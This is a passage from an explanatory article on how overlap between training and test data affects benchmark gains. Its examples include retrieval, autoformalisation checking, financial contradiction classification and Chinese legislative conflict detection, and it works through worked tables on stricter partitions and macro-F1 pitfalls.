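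The models' order by recall, the share of relevant passages that appear in the first 100 results, again changed. With similar training queries, SPLADE found 86.7% of relevant passages, the dense retriever 84.8% and the reranker 82.4%. Without similar queries, the figures were 81.2%, 78.9% and 81.5%, so the reranker came first.

Zhan and colleagues also compared ways of training a dense retriever. When they removed training queries similar to the TREC test queries, the standard version lost 8% of its recall and a network with random starting weights lost 30%. A version called coCondenser lost nothing, going from 0.641 to 0.644, but it had already trained on the text of the MS MARCO passages it later searched. Zhan and colleagues note that this kind of training may help less when the documents are new as well as the queries.

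Under the stricter partition, a gain can grow on one measure and shrink on another. With 45,000 training queries, training on hard negatives (wrong passages that are difficult to tell from right ones) raised the dense retriever's nDCG@10 by 0.014 when the training queries were similar to the test queries and by 0.023 when they were not. Recall rose by 0.013 with similar queries and did not change without them. Differences this small may be noise.

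To check whether the stricter score better predicts performance elsewhere, Zhan and colleagues trained 24 dense retrievers on similar queries and 24 on dissimilar ones, then tested all 48 on 14 other collections. Scores on a Covid-19 collection had a rank correlation of 0.84 with scores from the dissimilar condition and 0.54 with scores from the similar condition. The dissimilar condition also predicted performance better on eight other collections. This did not hold for the remaining five, most of which define relevance differently, for example as being a good counterargument.

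### A third of the test set shares text, and the score barely moves

Autoformalisation translates a problem from ordinary language into formal logic so that a program called a solver can work out the answer. Errors in the translation can go unnoticed. For example, if the translation reverses a "greater than" sign, the solver may still report that the conditions can be satisfied, as it would for the correct version.

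*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to detect such errors. The detector, GenV+HN, reads a problem and a proposed translation and estimates the probability that the translation is equivalent to a reference version it does not see. The main test set has 950 translations of 197 problems, and 260 of the translations are wrong in this hidden way.

The training and test data share no problem identifiers, but Singh and colleagues compared the normalised problem texts and found that 298 of the 950 test records (31.4%) had a problem that also occurred in training under another identifier. GenV+HN had an AUROC of 0.961 on all 950 records and 0.955 on the 652 whose problem text did not occur in training.

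The drop may be small because recognising a problem is not enough to determine the label. The label depends on whether the translation is correct, and the same problem can appear with both correct and incorrect translations. A model could still benefit from remembering a correct translation of the problem, but this seems to have made little difference to the overall score. The check may also have missed some overlap, because it would not match reworded problems.

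The 0.961 already includes the 652 unseen records, so the 0.006 is not the difference between scores on seen and unseen records. The score for the other 298 can't be found by subtraction either, because AUROC also depends on comparisons between records from the two groups.

Singh and colleagues give no baseline for the 652 records, so the stricter partition's effect on the gain from specially constructed wrong examples is unknown. On the full test set, the detector scored 0.956 without those examples and 0.005 higher with them. That gain is slightly smaller than the change from removing the shared texts, and it could be larger, smaller or absent on new problems. The detector would probably still beat a vote among five sampled translations, because its lead over the vote's score of 0.863 is much larger.

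### A higher score without the gain

Kumar, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2026) retrained their models using a regrouped split in *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text*. Each record is a short, self-contradictory passage in the style of a company report. One passage requires safety certification for all frontline staff, then makes it voluntary for some of them. The model has to classify the contradiction as one of 11 types, such as numerical, temporal or policy.

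Language models wrote 970 consistent base passages and then inserted contradictions to make 5,940 records, about six per base passage. In the original split, variants of one base passage could appear in both the training and test sets. The new split keeps all variants of a base passage in the same set.

Kumar and colleagues compared three inputs: the passage alone, the passage with two conflicting statements that another model picked out (predicted evidence), and the passage with the two statements recorded when the data were created (reference evidence).

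| Input | Accuracy, original split | Accuracy, passage-disjoint split | Gain over passage alone, original | Gain, passage-disjoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage alone | 61.9% | 63.0% | – | – |
| With predicted evidence | 63.3% | 63.0% | 1.4 points | 0.0 points |
| With reference evidence | 65.3% | 65.0% | 3.4 points | 2.0 points |

The passage-only model's accuracy rose by 1.1 points on the stricter split, even though the model could no longer rely on familiar passages. Sampling error alone could produce a difference of this size, and the two test sets, of 1,782 and 1,813 records, contain different passages in a different mix of categories, so the rise doesn't mean that the stricter split is easier. Kumar and colleagues take the absence of a fall as evidence against memorisation of the base passages, which is reasonable for this model. Recognising a base passage probably helps little,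 because its variants in the data can contain different types of contradiction.

The gain from predicted evidence nevertheless disappeared. On the new split, the models with and without it each got 1,142 of the 1,813 records right. They gave different labels to 119 records. The model with predicted evidence corrected 30 of the other model's errors and introduced 30 new ones, and both were wrong on the other 59. If the choice of test records were the only source of variation, the difference between the models' scores would have a standard error of about 8 records, or 0.4 points, and a true gain of 1.4 points would rarely show up as zero. However, variants of the same passage are not independent, and another training run might have given a different result.

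The 1.4-point gain is uncertain because it compares a single run with an average. The 63.3% comes from one seed, while the passage-only model's 61.9% is an average over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. With the same seed as the 63.3% run, the passage-only model scored 61.2%, which would make the original gain 2.1 points.

Both gains from evidence shrank, mostly because the passage-only baseline improved by 1.1 points, while the two versions with evidence each lost 0.3. The model that picks out the statements may be less accurate in unfamiliar passages, but that would not explain why the gain from reference evidence also shrank, since that gain does not depend on the model.

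### Scores and gains compared

Under the stricter partition, the gain can therefore disappear while the score stays stable, or grow while the score falls. Gains also grew in MuSiQue and in Liu and Tan's study of legislative conflicts.

The arrows in the following table run from the less strict to the stricter condition. The less strict condition is the whole test set for the formal translations and the repeated questions for Natural Questions. The search results are for 14,000 training queries, and the gains are calculated from unrounded scores.

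| Data and what becomes new | Method's score | Baseline's score | Gain | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human protein pairs: both proteins | Pairwise kernel: 0.85 → 0.58 | PIPE2: 0.77 → 0.59 | +0.08 → −0.01 | Both scores fall, gain disappears |
| Natural Questions: combination of parts | FiD: 78.9 → 40.0 | BART: 76.3 → 5.9 | +2.5 → +34.1 | Both scores fall, gain grows |
| Natural Questions: an entity | FiD: 78.9 → 47.7 | BART: 76.3 → 3.4 | +2.5 → +44.4 | Both scores fall, gain grows |
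| TREC search: queries | Dense retriever: 0.617 → 0.529 | ColBERT: 0.597 → 0.585 | +0.020 → −0.056 | Both scores fall, gain reverses |
| TREC search: queries | SPLADE: 0.596 → 0.488 | BM25: 0.485 → 0.490 | +0.111 → −0.002 | Only the method's score falls, gain disappears |
| Formal translations: problem text | GenV+HN: 0.961 → 0.955 | not reported | unknown | Score barely moves |
| Financial passages: base passage | Predicted evidence: 63.3 → 63.0 | Passage alone: 61.9 → 63.0 | +1.4 → 0.0 | Baseline rises, gain disappears |
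| Financial passages: base passage | Reference evidence: 65.3 → 65.0 | Passage alone: 61.9 → 63.0 | +3.4 → +2.0 | Baseline rises, gain shrinks |

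## What did the study of Chinese legislative conflicts find on its stricter partition?

In the study of Chinese legislative conflicts, the gain was about one point on the full test set and about three points on the strict subset. How much this difference shows about memorisation depends on what the models learned from and which records each subset contains.

### Higher laws and lower rules

Chinese law has four tiers: the constitution, national laws, administrative regulations and local rules. Each tier must agree with those above it, and the national legislature runs a review system to enforce this. Xinhua's *2,309 regulations filed with China's top legislature for review in 2025* (2025) includes judicial interpretations as well as regulations in its total. After review, the authorities revised one local rule that had set a minimum price of 120,000 yuan for ride-hailing cars.

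Some conflicts are not about numbers. Changhao, in *2025 Recording & Review Report*, describes a Chongqing rule that required rail operators to put up signs in line with the city's own standards. Citizens objected that, under national law, local standards can only be advisory. The reviewers agreed that the rule could be read as making them binding. A reader has to compare the rule with the law to see the problem.

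LCR-CN, a benchmark that Zhao and colleagues published in *Scientific Data* in 2026, contains 6,995 records. As Liu and Tan describe it, each record has a higher law a, a lower rule b and, if the two conflict, an expert's minimal revision v. Each record also has one of five labels: a conflict over responsibility, conditions, sanctions or definitions, or no conflict. The benchmark includes tasks for finding the relevant law and writing the revision, but Liu and Tan worked only on classification.

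The published split has 4,895 training, 1,404 validation and 696 test records. Liu and Tan dropped 67 training records that their program could not read or whose label was not one of the five, which left 4,828.

### Learning from the revisions

An ordinary classifier learns from a, b and the label. Liu and Tan also wanted to use v, because the expert's edit marks where the rule goes wrong. Their method, TypedCSIP, uses the revisions only in training. At test time it takes a and b as input, like the baseline.

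In the first stage, an encoder reads the law and the rule together and turns them into a vector. From this vector the model computes four scores, one for each type of conflict. For a training record with a conflict of type t, the loss to minimise is

BCE(s_t(a, b), 1) + Σⱼ BCE(sⱼ(a, v), 0) + Σⱼ≠ₜ (sⱼ(a, b) − sⱼ(a, v))²,

where sⱼ is the score for type j. BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is −ln σ(s) for a target of 1 and −ln(1 − σ(s)) for a target of 0, with σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The first term raises the score for the right type when the model reads the original rule. The second lowers all four scores when it reads the revision. The third penalises any change in the other three scores between the two versions. For a record without a conflict, the loss simply pushes all four scores down.

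In record R1 of the invented example, the Noise Act caps fines at 500 and the town's rule allows 900. Suppose the sanction score is 2 for the rule and −2 for the revision. Each of these scores adds 0.13 to the loss. If changing 900 to 500 also moves the condition score from −2 to −3, the third term adds 1, so training strongly favours connecting this edit with sanctions only.

The second stage trains a new five-class classifier on top of the encoder, using a, b and the label. Errors on rare classes count for more. The simpler version, v1, discards the four scores before this stage. The version Liu and Tan chose for their main test, v2, keeps them and adds half the first-stage loss to the classification loss. This was meant to stop the encoder from forgetting what it had learned.

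The method could therefore reuse memorised corrections, while the baseline could not because it never sees a revision. This is why Liu and Tan looked at pairs of law and revision when they checked for overlap.

### The registered result

Liu and Tan ran the comparison with two encoders. One is a Chinese version of the language model RoBERTa, from a family of models that learn by filling in hidden words in general Chinese text (Cui, Che and colleagues, 2019, *Pre-Training with Whole Word Masking for Chinese BERT*). Li, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *SAILER*, trained the other on court cases, to summarise the facts of a case in a vector from which two small decoders could restore hidden parts of the court's reasoning and decision.

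Before running the main test, Liu and Tan registered its design publicly, including 18 seeds and a rule for success. The mean gain in macro-F1 had to be at least 0.8 points, and two kinds of 95% interval had to lie above zero. One came from resampling the 18 differences between method and baseline, and the other was the usual Student-t interval,

mean ± 2.11 × s / √18,

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. Both intervals describe how much the gain varies between training runs, not how much it would vary with other test records.

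| Encoder | Baseline | TypedCSIP (v2) | Mean gain | Student-t interval | Runs with a positive gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 83.5 | 84.5 | +0.92 | 0.45 to 1.38 | 16 of 18 |
| SAILER | 83.3 | 84.6 | +1.29 | 0.60 to 1.97 | 16 of 18 |

Both encoders passed. An earlier registered test of v1 with nine seeds had narrowly failed the same rule on RoBERTa, with a mean gain of 1.09 points but an interval extending down to −0.10. Liu and Tan then doubled the number of seeds and switched to v2. They later ran v1 on the 18 new seeds and it gained 1.14 points, so the additions in v2 had not helped.

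The baseline is Liu and Tan's own version of the strongest single-model classifier in the study that introduced LCR-CN. They describe it in one place as encoding the law and the rule separately and joining the two vectors, and in another as processing them together, as TypedCSIP does. If the first description is right, part of TypedCSIP's gain over the baseline could come from processing the two texts together.

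A further control makes this unlikely. Liu and Tan trained the RoBERTa encoder for three extra epochs (passes through the data) on the ordinary task of filling in missing words in the laws and rules, then fine-tuned it in the same way as v1. Cui and colleagues recommend such extra training when a task's text is very different from the general text a model was first trained on. In this study, the extra training added only 0.15 points to the baseline. v1 scored 0.99 points higher than this control, with an interval of 0.61 to 1.38 from resampling seeds. Training with the revisions therefore seems to account for most of the gain on the full test set.

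The control does not show whether the elaborate loss is necessary. A simpler alternative would be to add each law with its revision to the training data as a "no conflict" record. Liu and Tan note that they did not test this or any other simple way of using the revisions.

### What the training and test records share

Liu and Tan counted the overlap between all three parts of the dataset under five keys. The table gives the number of distinct keys that occur in both parts, not the number of records affected.

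| Key | Training and validation | Training and test | Validation and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record identifier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Web address of the provision | 130 | 113 | 108 |
| Document title | 163 | 150 | 148 |
| Law and rule | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Law and revision | 745 | 387 | 219 |

The split looks clean under the first key, and only five complete inputs recur between training and test. The corrections overlap much more, because experts often make the same revision in response to different breaches of the same law. Training and test share 387 tuples of law and revision, which affect 452 of the 696 test records, leaving 244 in the tuple-new subset.

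For a stricter partition, Liu and Tan ignored the revision and hashed only the list of higher laws that each record cites. The strict subset is the 148 test records whose hash does not appear in the training data. Some of these records may still cite a law that appears in training, but in a new combination, because the program hashed each list as a whole. The other 548 test records cite a list that also occurs in training.

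Neither cut accounts for the validation set, which shares 219 law-and-revision tuples with the test set. Liu and Tan used the validation records to choose the best of five epochs for both the baseline and the method, not to train the models directly. Since the validation set also shares 745 tuples with the training set, this choice may favour epochs at which a model does well on corrections it saw in training.

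### The gain on each subset

Liu and Tan re-scored the saved predictions of all 18 runs on each subset and calculated the gain of v2 over the baseline. Student-t intervals are in brackets.

| Test records | Number | Gain with RoBERTa | Gain with SAILER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test set | 696 | +0.92 (0.45 to 1.38) | +1.29 (0.60 to 1.97) |
| Seen tuple of law and revision | 452 | −0.31 (−0.86 to 0.25) | +0.82 (−0.004 to 1.65) |
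| Tuple-new subset | 244 | +3.14 (1.75 to 4.52) | +2.35 (1.02 to 3.68) |
| Seen list of laws | 548 | +0.06 (−0.45 to 0.57) | +0.89 (0.15 to 1.64) |
| Strict subset | 148 | +3.28 (1.54 to 5.02) | +2.60 (0.76 to 4.45) |

With RoBERTa, the method has no measurable advantage on records whose laws occur in training, and its whole gain on the full test set comes from the rest. With SAILER, it gains something on both groups, but about three times as much on the strict subset.

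Liu and Tan take this as evidence against memorisation. They argue that if the method's gain came from what it had stored about particular laws, the gain should shrink on records where that information is of no use. The gain grew instead, which they call inconsistent with a shortcut based on the law alone. They make the same argument about the tuple-new subset and a shortcut based on the exact pair of law and revision.

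The study reports both cuts as auxiliary analyses, added after the main result was known, to which the registered rule does not apply. It notes that the subsets have different mixes of classes, and it makes no claim about why the gain differs between them or which records are harder. As a next step, it suggests a cut that would also remove records whose laws only begin with the same text. The growth could have other explanations, for example that the baseline copes worse with unfamiliar laws.

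The tables for the subsets contain only the gains, not the scores behind them. On the full test set, the RoBERTa baseline scored 83.5 and the method 84.5. The gain of 3.3 points on the strict subset could mean, for example, that the baseline fell to 76.7 and the method to 80.0, in which case both models depend on familiar laws and the baseline depends on them more. It could also mean that they rose to 86.7 and 90.0, in which case the strict subset is easier for both. Liu and Tan mention that both encoders scored higher on the tuple-new subset than on the records with a seen tuple, but most of that difference may come from how they calculated macro-F1.

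### The seen records include no harmless rules

Liu and Tan report how many records of each class are in the full test set, the tuple-new subset and the strict subset. The other columns below are calculated by subtraction, which works because every strict record is also tuple-new.

| Class | Full test set | Seen tuple | Tuple-new | Tuple-new, familiar laws | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 229 | 192 | 37 | 11 | 26 |
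| Condition | 164 | 121 | 43 | 18 | 25 |
| Sanction | 133 | 116 | 17 | 5 | 12 |
| Definition | 48 | 23 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| No conflict | 122 | 0 | 122 | 57 | 65 |
| Total | 696 | 452 | 244 | 96 | 148 |

All 122 records without a conflict are in the tuple-new subset, while 452 of the 574 records with a conflict (79%) share a tuple with training. This is probably because an expert has nothing to revise when a rule is lawful. If the dataset repeats the rule in place of a revision, a record without a conflict can share a tuple with training only if the same pair of rule and law appears there, and only five such pairs recur.

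The cut by tuple is therefore also a cut by label, because one group consists entirely of conflicts and the other is half conflicts and half lawful rules. The cut by law has the same problem to a lesser degree. Conflicts make up 90% of the test records with familiar laws, compared with 56% of the strict subset.

The missing class also distorts the scores. Liu and Tan always averaged F1 over all five classes and counted an undefined F1 as zero. They wanted to keep the average comparable if a random resample of the test set happened to contain no definition conflicts. The documentation for scikit-learn's *f1_score*, which has the settings they used, gives the formula

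F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the records a model correctly assigns to a class, FP those it wrongly assigns to it and FN those it misses. Without any lawful rules among the seen records, TP for "no conflict" is always 0. If a model wrongly calls some rule lawful, the F1 for this class is 0. If it never does, the F1 is undefined and counts as 0 as well. Even a perfect model would then have a macro-F1 of only

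(100 + 100 + 100 + 100 + 0) / 5 = 80.

Suppose a model did equally well on familiar and unfamiliar records, with an F1 of 80 for every type of conflict and 100 for "no conflict". Its macro-F1 would be 84 on the full test set, close to the real scores. On the records with a seen tuple it would be only 64, because the "no conflict" class is empty there and counts as zero. Liu and Tan attribute the lower scores on the seen records to a concentration of rare types of conflict. But the rarest type, definition conflicts, makes up 5% of the seen records and 10% of the tuple-new subset. The empty class is a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference.

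It does not explain why the gain is larger on new tuples, however. Both models get 0 for the empty class, so it shrinks the gain on the seen records by a fifth without changing its sign. One can undo this by averaging over the four types of conflict only:

| Average gain over the four types of conflict | Seen tuple | Tuple-new |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | −0.38 | +3.93 |
| SAILER | +1.03 | +2.94 |

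On this like-for-like measure the contrast between seen and new tuples becomes slightly larger, not smaller.

### Which classes improve

For the tuple-new subset, Liu and Tan also report the gain in F1 for each class.

| Class | Training records | Tuple-new test records | Gain with RoBERTa | Gain with SAILER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1,617 | 37 | +1.12 | +0.79 |
| Condition | 1,152 | 43 | +3.15 | +3.16 |
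| Sanction | 935 | 17 | +2.74 | +2.62 |
| Definition | 333 | 25 | +8.69 | +5.18 |
| No conflict | 791 | 122 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

The last two columns average 3.14 and 2.35, which match the gains on the whole subset. For condition and definition conflicts, the Student-t interval is above zero with both encoders.

Definition conflicts contribute most to the gain on the tuple-new subset. A fifth of each class's gain counts towards macro-F1, so this class supplies 1.74 of the 3.14 points with RoBERTa and 1.04 of the 2.35 points with SAILER. The class has only 25 test records, so its F1 gain of 8.69 points with RoBERTa may reflect very few changed answers. Suppose the baseline finds 18 of the 25 and wrongly assigns five other records to the class, which gives an F1 of 75. A model that finds two more and makes two fewer false assignments has an F1 of 83.3. Four or so changed answers in an average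 run can therefore account for more than half of RoBERTa's gain on the subset.

The last row of the table shows no improvement in the "no conflict" class. Liu and Tan use this to argue that the method's gain on the tuple-new subset did not come only from getting better at recognising lawful rules, which make up half of that subset. If it had, they reason, the "no conflict" class should have improved the most.

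The row shows that the gain comes from the types of conflict. But both models probably recognise nearly every lawful rule, which would leave the method almost no room to improve on that class. If a model labels all 122 lawful rules correctly, its F1 for the class is 100, and one error lowers this to 99.6. A single error in one of the 18 runs changes the average by 0.02 points, which is the whole difference between the two models with RoBERTa. If the models made many errors on these rules, their averages would be unlikely to be so close with both encoders.

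If so, something must make the lawful rules easy to recognise. It could be the comparison with the law, or a difference in wording between rules that experts corrected and rules they left alone. A baseline given only the rule would help to distinguish the two, but Liu and Tan did not include one.

### The 96 records in between

The seen records in the first cut share both a law and a revision with training, while those in the strict subset share neither. The other 244 − 148 = 96 test records have familiar laws but a new tuple, like T3 and T4 in the invented example. For these records, a model can reuse the law's usual label but not the exact revision.

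Comparing these 96 records with the strict subset would be the most direct test of whether familiarity with the law matters by itself, but Liu and Tan do not report the 96 separately. They include them in the tuple-new subset and again among the 548 records with familiar laws, where the other 452 have a seen tuple. The difference between 0.06 and 3.28 points with RoBERTa therefore combines the effects of a new law, a new revision and a different mix of labels.

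The published gains still give some idea of the answer. Dropping the 96 records from the tuple-new subset raises the gain from 3.14 to 3.28 points with RoBERTa and from 2.35 to 2.60 with SAILER. These increases, 0.15 and 0.25 points before rounding, are much smaller than the intervals for the two subsets, which are between 2.7 and 3.7 points wide. Almost all of the growth in the gain had already appeared in the tuple-new subset.

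If gains in macro-F1 could be averaged like gains in accuracy, the gain x on the 96 records would follow from

148 × 3.28 + 96 × x = 244 × 3.14,

which gives about 2.9 points for RoBERTa. The same calculation gives about 2.0 for SAILER. Macro-F1 does not average in this way, so the figures are only rough. Combining the strict subset with the other 548 records by the same method gives 0.75 and 1.26 points for the full test set, while the true gains are 0.92 and 1.29. Still, the estimates suggest that the method gained nearly as much under familiar laws as under new ones, provided the revision was new.

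The strict partition's 148 records are all among the 244 in the tuple-new subset, so the strict result is less of an independent confirmation than it seems. The gain is nearly the same on both sets. This rules out the possibility that the gain on the tuple-new subset came entirely from records with familiar laws, but it provides little evidence that the gain increases when the law is also new.

Even a separate result for the 96 records might be inconclusive. Both models probably label the 57 lawful rules correctly, so any difference between them would probably have to come from the 39 conflicts. Only five of those concern sanctions, and only five concern definitions. Recognising one more definition conflict would raise a model's recall for that class by 20 percentage points.

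Liu and Tan released the test predictions for both models, both encoders and all 18 seeds, 72 files in total. With these and the original dataset, anyone could score the 96 records without training a model, and could also calculate the missing scores of the method and the baseline on every subset.

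## Does a gain that grows on the stricter partition rule out memorisation?

A gain that grows on the stricter partition rules out one memorisation explanation, that the whole gain comes from reusing the component the partition removes. Reusing that component may still account for part of the gain, and the method may be reusing something else.

### What the argument excludes

Liu and Tan rejected memorised laws as the explanation because the gain was larger where the laws were new.

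The strong version of the explanation attributes the whole gain to reuse, so it predicts no gain on the strict subset, apart from chance. A reliably positive gain there refutes it, whether or not the gain grows.

The weak version attributes only part of the gain to reuse. To see how growth bears on it, split the gain in accuracy on each group of records:

gain on seen records = r + w_seen

gain on strict subset = w_strict

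Here r is the part of the gain that comes from reusing the component, which is the method's benefit from reuse minus the baseline's, and w is the rest of the gain. The second line has no r because the component is new.

If the rest of the gain is the same in both groups, r is the first gain minus the second. A gain that grows on the strict subset then makes r negative, which means that the baseline benefited more from reuse than the method did. But r can still be positive if w_strict exceeds w_seen by more than the gain grows. Growth therefore counts as evidence against the weak version, because the more the gain grows, the larger the difference between w_strict and w_seen that something other than reuse must explain.

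The following invented cases start from the earlier pooled-score example. The baseline is 90% accurate on seen records and 50% accurate on strict ones, and 80% of the test records are seen.

| Method | Accuracy, seen | Accuracy, strict | Gain, seen | Gain, strict | Gain, all records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| B | 95 | 50 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 98 | 52 | 8 | 2 | 6.8 |
| D | 92.5 | 60 | 2.5 | 10 | 4 |

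Method B fits the strong version. Its gain of 4 points on the full test set disappears when the component is new.

Method C's 2-point gain on the strict subset refutes the strong version, that all of the gain comes from reuse. But most of Method C's overall gain may still come from reuse. If the part that doesn't come from reuse is 2 points on both the seen records and the strict subset, reuse accounts for 6 of the 8 points gained on seen records and 4.8 of the 6.8 points gained overall.

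Method A shows the same pattern that Liu and Tan found with RoBERTa, where nearly all the gain came from records with new laws. Reuse of the component does not explain its 10-point gain on the strict subset.

Method D's gain also grows on the stricter partition, but for a reason unrelated to memorisation. D improves only one class of record, by 25 points in both groups. That class makes up 10% of seen records and 40% of strict ones, so D gains 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 points on seen records and 0.4 × 25 = 10 points on strict ones. On the full test set, D gains as much as B.

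### The baseline may remember more

Method A's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% on the strict subset, and the baseline's falls from 90% to 50%, so the method's gain grows from 0 to 10 points. If the two groups are equally hard, familiarity with the component adds 30 points to the method's accuracy and 40 to the baseline's. Both then rely heavily on memorised material, and the gain grows because the baseline relies on it more.

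As in Liu and Tan's study, the gains alone cannot reveal this. Researchers should report the scores of both models on both groups.

With saved predictions, one can run a more specific check by counting how often a model's wrong answer on seen records is the label that usually went with that component in training. In the invented legal example, answering "no conflict" for T4 would be such an error. If the baseline makes many more of these errors than the method, it probably relies more on the usual label.

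The gain on new laws is still useful under this explanation. A method that stores less about each law, or relies less on what it stores, may be what a user with new laws needs. But the growing gain does not rule out memorisation.

### Room for improvement and the mix of classes

In the invented cases, the baseline gets 10% of seen records and 50% of strict records wrong. A method that corrects a fifth of the errors in each group gains 2 percentage points on seen records and 10 on strict ones. The gain is five times as large on strict records only because the baseline makes more errors there.

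One can allow for this by calculating the share of errors removed,

(method's accuracy − baseline's accuracy) / (100 − baseline's accuracy),

which is 20% in both groups here. For method A it is 0% on seen records and 20% on strict ones, so a lack of room does not fully explain A's growth.

Another check is to compare the strict subset with seen records of similar difficulty. Choosing the difficult records by the baseline's errors biases the result, because the method can only match or beat the baseline on records the baseline got wrong. Using a third, separately trained model to judge difficulty is safer.

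Method D's gain grows on the strict subset because the mix of classes differs from that of the seen records. Weighting each class's gain on the strict subset by that class's share of the seen records removes this effect. For D this gives 0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 0 = 2.5 points, the same as its gain on seen records.

This calculation does not work for macro-F1. One can instead draw many random samples of seen records with the strict subset's class mix and score each sample. In the legislative data, the records with familiar laws include enough lawful rules for matched samples of about 130 records. The records with a seen law-and-revision tuple cannot be matched this way because none of them is a lawful rule.

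Records matched on the label can still differ in other ways. Those with new laws might be longer or cite more laws, and a method that handles long texts better would gain more on them.

### Reuse through another component or a near-copy

A record may count as strict because the law it cites has no exact match in the training data, yet still share a town, a template or a revision with training records. It may also cite an amended version of a law that is in the training data, because exact hashing treats the amended text as new. In all these cases, memorisation could contribute to the gain on the strict subset.

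The obvious check is to re-score after also excluding test records that share other attributes with the training data, such as the town. If the gain stays about the same without shared towns, it probably does not depend on them. To test for near-copies, one can sort the records in the stricter partition by their similarity to the closest training record. A gain from near-copies should shrink as that similarity falls.

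Rewording makes near-copies much harder to find. In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for training texts that had the same content as a test problem but different wording. They compared embeddings of benchmark problems with embeddings of 1% of the pretraining data and all the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, a language model with public training data. Language models then judged whether the closest matches were equivalent. Every problem in the programming benchmark MBPP had at least one match judged equivalent, as did 76% of the problems in CodeForces, another programming benchmark.

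Spiesberger and colleagues also measured how these duplicates affect scores. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or reworded copies of half a benchmark and tested it on both halves. MuSR, the other benchmark in the table below, tests reasoning about stories.

| Training data | Gain on the copied half | Gain on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP, exact copies | 17 points | 2 points |
| MBPP, reworded copies | 9 points | 7 points |
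| MuSR, exact or reworded copies | about 20 points | about 20 points |

With exact copies of MBPP, the contrast between the halves is what one would expect from memorised answers. The halves differ by only 2 points when the model trains on reworded copies of the test problems, even though there would have been no gain on either half without that training. Comparing seen and unseen problems would therefore make it seem that the reworded copies hardly mattered.

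The model must have learned something that the problems in a benchmark have in common, which is more than recall of single items. What it learned did not usually help on other benchmarks. For example, training on MuSR copies did not change scores on a similar set of detective puzzles. However, training on reworded MBPP problems did raise scores on HumanEval, another programming benchmark. Some of the gain may also come from the worked solutions in the training data, which a stronger model had written.

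A gain on the strict subset of one benchmark can therefore reflect familiarity with that benchmark's kind of problem. Testing on a related benchmark from another source would help distinguish that familiarity from a broader skill.

### A category shared by old and new documents

Even when every test document is new, its category may have appeared in the training data. A well-documented example is Chinese legal case retrieval, where systems rank past judgments by their relevance to a description of a new case, and most of the ranking may depend on the criminal charge.

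Liu, Tan and Liu (2026), in *Charge as a Construct-Validity Factor in Chinese Legal Case Retrieval*, tested a rule that needs no trained model. It puts all cases with the same main charge as the query first and orders the cases within each group by BM25. On the benchmark LeCaRDv2, the rule closed 99.2% of the gap in nDCG@10 between BM25 alone and the best trained system. It closed 84.3% of the gap on the older LeCaRDv1, but clearly trailed the best system on a third benchmark, CAIL2022.

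In LeCaRDv2, 97% of candidate cases with the same charge as the query were relevant, compared with 22% of the others. This is largely because the annotation guidelines reserve the highest grades for cases that match the query in the key elements of the crime, and these elements mostly determine the charge.

Putting each judgment in either the training set or the test set, but not both, would not change this. The test judgments would be new, but charges such as theft and fraud would still be familiar. A model that learned to recognise charges in training could gain at least as much on the strict subset as on the full test set, without comparing the facts of the cases in any detail.

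Holding the category fixed tests how much of a gain depends on it. When Liu and colleagues ranked only candidates with the same charge as the query, the advantage of the trained system KELLER over BM25 fell from 0.103 to 0.026, so about a quarter of it remained when the charge could not help. The audit shows that charge is enough to obtain most of the score on LeCaRDv2, but not that KELLER obtains its score this way.

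Lawyers want cases with the same charge, so relying on the charge is a fault only if the score is taken to measure skill at comparing facts within a charge. In the legislative data, the area of law could be a similar cue. For instance, a new traffic law may resemble other traffic laws in the training data, and local rules may breach them in the same ways.

### Exposure before fine-tuning

Splitting the fine-tuning data doesn't change what the model learned earlier. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of 70% of the test data from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. If someone fine-tuned the finished model on half of ZebraLogic and tested it on the other half, the two halves would not overlap, but the model would already have trained on most of the test puzzles.

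Legal models have the same problem. Liu and colleagues note that the developers of the retrieval model BGE-M3 list LeCaRDv2 among its fine-tuning datasets. They also note that nobody has verified that any of the main systems in the audit had no exposure to it.

When the method and the baseline start from the same pretrained model, as in the legislative study, both have had the same exposure to the pretraining text, but that exposure can still affect the gain if the method makes better use of what the model already stores. National laws are widely available online, so the general Chinese text used to train an encoder may include many of the laws in the strict subset. One could check by testing on laws that postdate the encoder's training data, or by searching that data if it is public.

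Invented facts, such as the events made up by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, avoid the problem altogether. In one test on the event split, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the training documents mixed with ordinary web text, then asked it four-option questions about all the events, including the third that were held out of training. They did not train it on the questions.

| Questions about | Number | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain |
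|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 1,984 | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Events held out of training | 1,052 | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

The model gained almost as much on events it had never read about. Training on web text alone did not produce this gain, so the fictional documents caused it. But the model could not have learned most of the held-out facts from those documents.

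Part of the explanation is a flaw in the questions. The procedure for choosing wrong answers put the phrase "Western and Eastern" among the options for nearly a third of the questions, and the untrained model often chose it. Of the 183 held-out questions that the model got right only after training, 54 were ones where it had previously chosen this phrase. The proportion was similar for questions about the trained events (93 of 357). A model can learn from the style of the documents that such a phrase is an unlikely answer, without learning any of the facts.

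The remaining improvement has no clear explanation. Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared the names and words in the documents behind the newly correct answers and found no unusual overlap between training and held-out events. They conclude that the model mostly learned general patterns in the fictional data, not individual facts, though they also suspect that the documents overlap more across events than they intended. Because the model also improved on held-out events, remembering particular events can't explain all of the improvement, but this gain doesn't mean that the model knows the held-out events.

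### Training with and without the source

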